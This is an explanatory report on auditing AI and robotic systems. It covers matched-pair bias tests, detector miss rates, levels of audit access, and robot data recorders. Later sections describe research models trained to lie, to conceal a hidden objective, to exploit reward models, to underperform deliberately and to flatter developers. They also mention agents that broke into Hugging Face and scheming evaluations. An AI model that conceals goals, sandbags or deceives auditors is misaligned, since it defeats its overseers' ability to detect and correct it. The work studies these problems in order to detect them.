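Real applicants differ in many ways, so an auditor who finds a gap in a sample cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it. An auditor who can submit her own cases can use matched pairs to avoid this problem. Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

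Only pairs with different decisions say anything about the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, called back only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, *b* and *c*:

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

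Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Comparing pairs also takes far fewer cases than comparing separate groups. With separate groups, an auditor needs about 19,200 people in each, in the worst case, to estimate a gap within one percentage point. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different decisions in only 5.8% of pairs, and at that rate an auditor would need about 2,200 pairs for the same precision.

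After correction for 14 tests, seven of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3 points, and six showed no clear gap in either direction. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023, and its bias may not have been typical of models from that time.

Matched pairs can start from real records too. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used 3,000 real transcripts to test 18 models that assess call-centre staff. One of its measures is the flip rate, or how often a judgement changes when the researchers alter a detail that should not matter.

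The method works only if the pair differs in just one respect. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), a model that interprets images and text picks a robot's path for people such as "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American". If the model chose different paths for Tom and Mary, an auditor could not tell whether gender, age or origin was responsible. Pairs that differ only in name have a milder form of this problem because names also suggest social class.

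### Tests that create bias or hide it

The way an auditor asks the question can affect the measured bias more than the applicant's name does. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés, varying hints about the applicant's ethnic background, and had nine models compare them in pairs. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection-rate ratio against applicants of Anglo background was 0.39, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they also tended to choose one with an extra section. Once they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

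Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found that order affected comparisons between résumés. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, in six formats that included scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is probably the most careful of these audits. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first in a ranking was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect, but the data were too noisy to show that position reliably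 matters more.

A finding of "no bias" means little if the test could not have detected bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from chance. Changing the wording of the instructions at first seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants, but they then found that the Black names in that part of the experiment happened to be on weaker applications. When both groups had the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01.

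Current models may still discriminate by name despite these results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that looked fair with a short prompt and an instruction to avoid bias became biased when the prompt also included a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations sounded neutral and did not mention race or sex, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

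The two studies are compatible, since Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and deliberately minimal prompts. Their result doesn't show how the same models would behave inside an employer's software, with pages of company instructions. An outsider who tests the finished product tests it with those instructions in place, even if she never sees them. For this purpose, she may be better placed than a researcher with full access to the bare model.

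Karvonen and Marks also show how deeper access helps examiners find the cause of a bias. The models they tested treated members of alumni groups at Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, differently from members of groups at Georgetown and Emory. This difference could have been due to something other than race, such as the colleges' prestige. The researchers therefore used unrelated examples to find the patterns in the models' activations that corresponded to race, then neutralised those patterns. The gap shrank considerably, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college.

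There is less evidence about agents that take many steps. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test what agents do rather than what they say, but every decision in the benchmark comes from a single request to a model. In one version, the model can ask for more information, but it never receives any. An agent that searches the web for information about an applicant could pick up bias that such tests would not detect.

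### Searching for the worst-treated group

A system can treat women fairly on average and Black people fairly on average but still treat Black women badly. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, found several such patterns in two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They asked the models to make choices for robots, such as how far to trust a co-worker or whether to expect an office to be dirty. Mistral gave a probability of about 0.2 that a white autistic man's office was dirty, and about 0.5 for a Black autistic man's. Both models also associated dirty rooms with "gypsy" people but not with "Romani" people, although the words refer to the same group.

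An auditor can have software try every combination of characteristics and report the group with the worst result. But some group always comes last, even if only by chance, so the worst result may not be evidence of bias. Morla and colleagues made a related mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same model, found that the spread was about 2.4 times as large, and took this for substantial bias. But for normally distributed noise, the range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so comparing six values with two accounted for almost all of the apparent bias.

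After correcting this, Morla and colleagues found only a small effect in hiring, in which names suggesting white men got the lowest scores. A simple safeguard for any subgroup search is to split the cases in half at random, search one half for the worst-treated group, and test only that group on the other half.

### Pedestrians that cars miss

A driverless car can treat pedestrians differently because it fails to detect some of them. A 2019 audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States. All eight were significantly worse at detecting children than adults, missing 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average.

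The images included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but that is enough to estimate the gap in miss rates for one detector to within about four percentage points. The comparison by skin tone is less conclusive. The average miss rates were almost equal, at 30.2% for light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% for dark-skinned pedestrians, but with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, the margin of error for a single detector can also reach about four points. Individual detectors also differed more than the averages show, and three of them missed light-skinned people significantly more often.

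The detectors also had a gender gap that did not show in the averages, and an auditor who tested only in daylight would not have found it. By day, the detectors missed about 17% of both men and women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

Li and colleagues think children's small size is the likely cause of the age gap, because both children and undetected pedestrians tend to take up less of the image. An auditor could test this by comparing children with adults far enough away to appear equally small. If the gap disappeared, she could recommend sharper cameras. If it remained, the training data would be a more likely cause.

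### Pedestrians that cars see but do not stop for

Language models could introduce bias if they decided when a car should yield to pedestrians. Human drivers already show such bias. In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for a car to stop. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models for similar behaviour, but did not test the software of any particular car.

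An ideal test would use pairs of photographs that differ only in the pedestrian, but such pairs are hard to find. Yoldas and colleagues therefore turned street images into 3,157 written scenes, each with a pedestrian about to cross, and removed any mention of who the pedestrian was. They then added descriptions such as "female" or "blind" and asked four language models whether to stop.

Qwen-3, a small model that can run on a local computer, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender the scene did not mention, but for only 61% of those described as female. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of those in every other disability category. For GPT-4o, a larger model, most differences were insignificant, and some of the significant ones were only about half a percentage point.

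The result for paralysed pedestrians could come from misreading an odd scene rather than from prejudice, because a model might infer that a paralysed person cannot be about to step into the road. The person would be in danger either way, but the developer would need a different fix.

Yoldas and colleagues devised a second test, for models that interpret images, that doesn't require knowing the pedestrians' true identities. They first ask the model whether the pedestrian means to cross and whether the car must stop to let them cross safely. If the model answers yes to both, its decision to stop should not depend on the pedestrian's identity. They then ask separately whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian's skin tone, gender or religion is. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as having "fair white" skin and for none of those it classified as having dark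 skin.

This second test is weaker because the photographs differ in other ways. A pedestrian in shadow might look darker-skinned to the model and also be harder to see. The low stopping rates are a more basic problem than the gap between them. The four models' median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% in scenes that each model had just classified as requiring a stop. An examiner should report that such a model is unfit to drive before discussing which group it treats worst.

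### When nobody recorded race or age

An outside auditor often has a system's decisions but no record of the sensitive attribute. The system may also lack that record but infer the attribute from other details, as the hiring program described earlier did from college rank. The résumés in Chen and Xiao's study had no names and all listed the same language, but models still identified the background each résumé was meant to suggest 76% of the time from details such as community work. When the hints were faintest, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. The inference did little harm here, since suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

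The auditor can ask people about themselves, which usually gives the best labels, but those who reply may differ from those who do not. She can also have annotators judge from pictures, as Li and colleagues did. Their two annotators agreed closely but could have made the same mistakes. According to *TrustSkin* (2025), skin-tone labels also vary with the lighting, the sensor and the annotator. Judging by appearance suits some questions, since a camera responds to how someone looks, not how they identify.

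An auditor can also infer the attribute from clues such as surname and address, but even a fairly accurate method can badly distort the result. Suppose 10% of loan applicants belong to a minority, the lender approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else, and the auditor's method mislabels 10% of each group. Out of 1,000 applicants, she correctly labels 90 as minority and mislabels 90 others as minority. Half of her "minority" group is therefore mislabelled, and its approval rate appears to be 50%. She measures a gap of just under 10 points, when the true gap is 20.

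The error can also make the racial gap look larger than it is. If the lender rejects people from poor districts and the auditor infers race partly from district, she will label white residents of those districts as minority applicants. To correct for such errors, she needs a smaller sample of people who have stated their own race, to measure how often the method is wrong and for whom.

Matched pairs avoid the problem because the auditor sets the attribute herself. They should be her first choice if she can submit her own cases, although they show only how the system responds to a cue such as a name, not how many real people it harms. Asking the model to guess people's demographics, as Yoldas and colleagues did, is useful mainly when real labels are unavailable. This method failed on GPT-4o because a safeguard against misuse made the model refuse to guess demographics from images.

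### What IEEE 7003 asks a developer to write down

A developer's own records can save an outsider much of this work. IEEE 7003-2024, a free-to-read standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering body IEEE (2024), includes criteria for choosing the data used to check a system for bias. It also has guidelines on setting and communicating the system's "application boundaries", the uses for which the developer designed and validated it. Finally, it suggests ways to prevent users from misinterpreting the system's output, for instance by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

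According to the IEEE working group, the standard centres on a "bias profile", a record that stays with the system throughout its life cycle. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which sells help with compliance, says the work includes identifying stakeholders and documenting bias considerations. The working group uses "bias" more broadly than this report does, to include intentional differences that serve a purpose, such as a robot speaking more loudly to users who are hard of hearing.

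An auditor could read the profile as a list of claims to test. If a care robot's developer validated its speech recogniser on adults under 70, she would start by testing it with users in their eighties. If the developer restricted the robot to private homes, she would check whether care homes were buying it anyway. She could also compare the listed stakeholders with the people she saw around the robot. If a group was missing from the list, she could check for bias against it, because the developer probably never did. A complete profile shows that the developer considered bias, but the auditor still has to measure how the robot behaves.

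### When a gap is unjustified

A difference in how a system treats groups counts as bias only if it is unjustified, and an examiner cannot determine that from the statistics alone. In the study by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave low rescue priority to people described as "able-bodied" and "white". Low priority for able-bodied people might be defensible, since disabled people may be less able to escape a disaster without help, but it is hard to think of a good reason for giving white people low priority.

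An auditor can do three things to narrow the disagreement. She can compare people who are alike in the ways that matter for the decision, such as applicants with the same qualifications. This can hide bias if the qualification is itself unfair. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, comparing men and women with equal ratings would make a biased promotion system look fair. She can also check whether the feature behind the gap predicts anything the decision is supposed to depend on. A warehouse might have a reason to ask whether applicants can lift 20 kilograms, but an accounting firm would not. Finally, she can look for another design that does the job about as well with a smaller gap.

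Explaining why the pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults does not justify the gap. If children are harder to detect because they are small, the maker has not singled them out, but a car that misses 44% of them is still dangerous, and children are also less able to judge traffic. The maker could fit better cameras or have the car drive more slowly near schools. An auditor can measure how much each change would reduce the gap and how much money or travel time it would require. A regulator, or the public, then has to decide how much of the remaining gap to accept.

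## How much access an audit needs

An auditor can measure some biases using only a product's public interface, by submitting matched pairs of inputs and counting the results. But Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their paper became a standard starting point for debates about access, and researchers have since begun to measure how much difference access makes.

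### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues object to black-box testing mainly because a system has far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor has to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a failure that only an odd combination of words triggers. She also cannot study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to help a stalker, she cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer, so she does not know what would happen if the filter failed. A developer who learns her test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. The system's own explanations are unreliable too. The hiring models, for example, gave neutral reasons for biased choices.

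White-box access gives the auditor better ways to search for problems. With the model's weights, she can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the output. She can use them to work towards an input that makes the system fail instead of guessing at one. She can also train the model on a few more examples to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

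Activations can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with only black-box access could do no more than collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor with the activations could train a classifier to predict from them whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier failed, the chatbot would probably have no internal record of the user's politics to act on. A better classifier might still succeed, so the strength of this evidence depends on the classifier's quality.

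The case for white-box access is weaker for language models than for image recognition. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on the closed ones, which any outsider can do.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works regardless of the system's internal design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that an audit often needs more access. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but this is true only if the developer connects the auditor to the real system and passes on its real answers.

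### Measuring what access adds

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an experiment in which they replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had. At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's answers. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answers, such as the probability of each word. Later levels added the activations of one hidden layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different data and random starting points.

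Researchers have tried to work out how much of one kind of access makes up for a lack of another. If a company refuses to reveal a model's activations, for example, an auditor may be able to reach the same accuracy by asking for more queries instead.

One task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of a yes-or-no classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for it. Each classifier took five inputs, including one sensitive attribute. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, and its score was the average error of its estimates. More access reduced the error by only one to three percentage points, while more queries reduced it by four to ten points if the probe was reasonably large. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's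 outputs.

Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they replaced the model's response with its response to the most similar input that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The probe had to distinguish honest responses from substituted ones.

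The measure for this task was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen substituted response than to a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Probes given only the classifiers' decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, adding the numerical score behind each decision raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers lose.

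The last task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users asked whether a statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
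|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting substituted answers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
| Detecting lies | One hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

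For lie detection, a little access to a model's hidden layers helped more than a lot of extra data. Probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts, while probes without that access scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. Combining one hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98. Results varied considerably between models, however. Probes that used only the text of replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral's model with too little evidence.

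Goyal and colleagues also tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In one, a user announced a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model deliberately answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. With full access and the maximum data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On deliberately incorrect answers, it fell to 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than guessing. More access and more data sometimes made detection worse, perhaps because the probes had learned traces of the instruction to deceive instead of signs of lying in general.

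These differences matter more in practice than they appear to from the AUROC figures. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, and an auditor sets the cut-off so that 1% of honest replies are flagged. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would then catch about 72% of lies, and one with 0.67 would catch about 4%. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, even the better detector would raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it caught.

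### How far these results carry

The fairness result is likely to hold for larger systems, although the classifiers were tiny. Goyal and colleagues allowed at most 100 queries, and a real auditor can often send far more. If she simply compared approval rates over 100 queries, split evenly between two groups, her average error would be at most about eight percentage points. With 1,540 queries, it would be at most about two points. More queries therefore leave less error for access to activations to reduce.

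The other results are less informative about white-box access, because the probes never had it in Casper and colleagues' sense. Even at the highest access level, they received activations but no weights, so they could not calculate gradients or retrain the model, which are two of the main advantages that Casper and colleagues claim. An auditor with the weights could catch a substituted answer without a probe by running the query herself and comparing the results.

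The researchers also had labelled data. To detect substituted answers, they trained the probes on about 1,050 models for which they knew which responses were honest. Auditors rarely get such data, and companies are unlikely to supply labelled examples of their own deception.

In other respects the probes were at a disadvantage. Goyal and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because other methods might do better. For lie detection, an auditor who can ask repeated questions may have a better black-box method, the one researchers used to identify the lies in the first place. They asked each model the same questions under neutral conditions and noted when its answers changed. This would fail only if the model also lied under neutral conditions, which is what an auditor would fear most from a deceptive model.

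### Searching for a hidden objective

The probe in the tasks above had a known target, but auditors often don't know what to look for. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret fault and others try to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to exploit those supposed preferences. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. Further training taught the model to conceal its objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, including a team that had the weights and training data. The team that failed had access only to the API, the interface through which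 customers' software sends queries.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team lacked deeper access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The game also cannot show how much access to the weights helped, as distinct from access to the training data.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes a rerun of the game with AI agents, which provides more trials. Under realistic conditions, an agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for interpreting activations and a search engine for the training data were both key to finding the objective. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its success rate may not be typical.

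Other researchers have worked on an open copy of the model. In a baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the copy admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time when questioned. But *Diff Mining* (2026) looked for words whose output scores had changed because of the hidden training, and found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate". An auditor might therefore get useful leads without seeing any activations, if the company also let her query a version from before the suspect training.

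The largest comparison of tools is less favourable to white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

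The best tools were black-box tools that used a second model to write many varied prompts. One had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the audited model write the user's next message, which gave a rate of 53.2%. This method exposed the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, because those models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A third tool wrote the first words of the audited model's reply and let it finish, which gave a rate of 51.6%.

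White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker concealment training. On the models hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools misled the agent. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

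This is evidence about current tools, not the limits of access. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes received good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable investigator might do better. They also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Still, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting models, also concludes that current tools for reading activations give auditing agents no clear gains.

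Researchers planted the faults in all these games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that nobody knows whether a tool that finds implanted behaviour also finds behaviour that arises naturally. An auditor with a limited budget should probably still ask first for control over the format of her prompts, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. This is a modest request, and in these tests such control helped more than access to activations.

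### Assurance levels

A company can offer auditors time, documents, interviews and inspections as well as access to its model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues combine these in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the company | What an audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
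| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with output scores and written reasoning | Selected documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, power to remove safeguards | Safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments, some training data | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
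| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, hardware checks | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

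In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, but that AAL-3 would take until at least early 2027 and AAL-4 until late 2027, even with heavy investment.

The levels differ most in what the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, she takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, she gathers her own evidence but assumes that her samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that when the stakes are very high, it would not satisfy someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat. They compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms control treaties.

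With enough queries, an AAL-1 auditor could measure a fairness gap about as precisely as an AAL-3 auditor, so a higher level does not make every finding more accurate. But the AAL-3 auditor would have much better reason to believe that customers use the system she tested. She could also check for other systems, since a company's staff may use a riskier version than the public does.

Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it tests models for AI companies and is preparing to do embedded testing.

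GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, including to internal systems, staff and documents. Under its proposal, evaluators would assess at least how the company monitors its agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

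### Matching access to the claim

Black-box access may be enough to disprove a claim about what a system always or never does, because a single counterexample can refute it. For example, one video of a driverless car failing to yield to a pedestrian would disprove a company's claim that its cars always yield. Supporting such a claim usually takes more access, because even a thousand videos of cars yielding would not prove it.

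Auditing software agents is more complicated because a customer sees the conversation but not everything the agent does. *PROBE* (2026) trains an AI auditor that plays the customer and tries to get an agent to break its company's rules. This auditor sees only what a customer would see, while 20 automated checks examine the full record, including the agent's actions. An outside auditor who lacks that record might provoke a breach without knowing it. Even with the record, an auditor has to consider how often each rule came up, because an agent cannot break a rule about refunds if nobody asks for one.

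Claims about a model's past require the most access to verify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to show about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control: that training did not reward it, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning that led to it. An auditor can test a finished model, but she needs training records and complete internal logs to check what happened during training and internal use.

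The table gives the least access that could support various ethical claims, assuming that the auditor has enough time and test cases.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A lender's program approves women at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men | Black-box, with a realistic sample of applications | Whether the sample resembles real applicants |
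| Changing an applicant's name alters fewer than 1% of decisions | Black-box, with matched pairs | Names and job types nobody tested |
| Changing only an applicant's race never alters the decision | White-box, for a proof that covers every input | Indirect effects, such as reliance on college rank; large models are too big for exact proofs |
| A robot's speech recogniser detects refusals equally well from all groups of users | Black-box access to the recogniser itself, with labelled recordings | Accents and room noise missing from the recordings |
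| The robot's decision software never calls for help within a minute of a reported refusal | Outside-the-box: the source code | Whether the recogniser reports every refusal |
| An agent has never made a payment without approval | Outside-the-box: the full log of its actions and approvals | Whether the log is complete |
| Everyone whose voice trained the recogniser gave consent | Outside-the-box: the training data and consent records | Whether the records are genuine |
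| The answers an auditor received came from the model she was asked to audit | White-box: the weights, to rerun her queries | Whether customers use the same model |
| A model does not tell a particular, known kind of lie | Black-box, if it answers honestly under neutral conditions; otherwise grey-box, with labelled examples | Other kinds of lie |
| A model has no hidden objective | None yet; weights and training data allow the most thorough search | Objectives the search missed |
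| A company runs no riskier system in secret | AAL-4 access to all its computing and premises | New methods of evasion |

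## Records and readable rules built in for examiners

A company cannot give examiners logs that its system never kept. If a care robot ignores a fall, how much an inspector can learn afterwards depends on what the robot's designers chose to record, perhaps years earlier, and whether they stored its rules in a form the inspector can read.

### A flight recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. Investigators are meant to open the recorder, so the name is unrelated to "black-box access". Winfield and Jirotka call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

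*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It stores users' commands and the robot's replies as they occur. It can also store sound and the robot's decisions, with a reason for each decision. In one sample record, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors show higher readings than the others, so an investigator could check the reason against the sensor data.

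The draft sets no minimum period for the records to cover, and new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. Every field in the robot's operating records is optional except times and bookkeeping, and that includes the field for the decision. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft with a recorder that logs little more than the time, so a buyer should ask which fields the recorder fills in.

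The decision fields matter because different faults can produce the same outward behaviour. Suppose a fallen user mumbles, and the robot waits a minute before calling for help. It may have taken the mumble for a refusal, or it may not have noticed the fall until then. The sound and movement data would be the same in both cases. Charisi and colleagues therefore want the recorder to store the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that applies its ethical rules. If the robot simulates its options, as the one in Bristol does, investigators could then replay its predictions and see which alternatives it rejected.

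A car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds of data, compared with 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). It also has to take readings more often than a care robot's recorder, because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a further log of when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use this log to establish whether a person or the software was driving. The log does not have to record why the software chose a manoeuvre, which an investigator would need to know to check whether it complied with Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

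### Investigating staged accidents

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues also work through an invented accident in which an elderly woman called Rose falls from a chair and her care robot never raises the alarm. The robot's recorder contains no sign of the fall, but it shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's sensors for a day, that its own sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The log doesn't show what caused the sensor errors, but a cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant every week. The investigators recommend a backup connection, and alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.

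The RoboTIPS project, which developed the recorder, then staged accidents with volunteers. RoboTIPS (2025) reports on its website that in July 2022 two investigators correctly worked out a Pepper robot's part in a staged care accident. In February 2024, the project staged a warehouse accident involving a powered exoskeleton, which Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. The recorder stored 12 values every second. All of them dropped to zero when the wearer fell, so the investigators knew that the exoskeleton had lost power.

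The investigators were less sure about an earlier scuffle, in which the wearer might have pushed a colleague. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms, but a fault had left out the readings from its muscle sensors. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert. Neither account compares these teams with investigators who had no log, so it is unclear how much difference the recorder made.

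### Rules that a regulator can read

Charisi and colleagues also suggest storing a robot's ethical rules in a file on the robot, which regulators could read directly and compare with the relevant standard. The file would be written in an "Ethics Markup Language", perhaps based on XML, a common format for structured text. The language was only an idea in 2017, but SLEEC rules would suit it well, since software can already translate them into logic.

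Charisi and colleagues warn that such a file would need protection from hackers. If the robot takes its rules from the file, anyone who can edit the file can change how the robot behaves. For example, if a rule in the file blocks emergency calls for 1 minute after a refusal, an intruder could change the 1 to 600 and leave a fallen user on the floor for ten hours. As one defence, the regulator could digitally sign the approved file, and the maker could design the robot to reject any file without a valid signature. The inspector would still have to confirm that the decision software uses this file rather than a different, built-in version of the rules.

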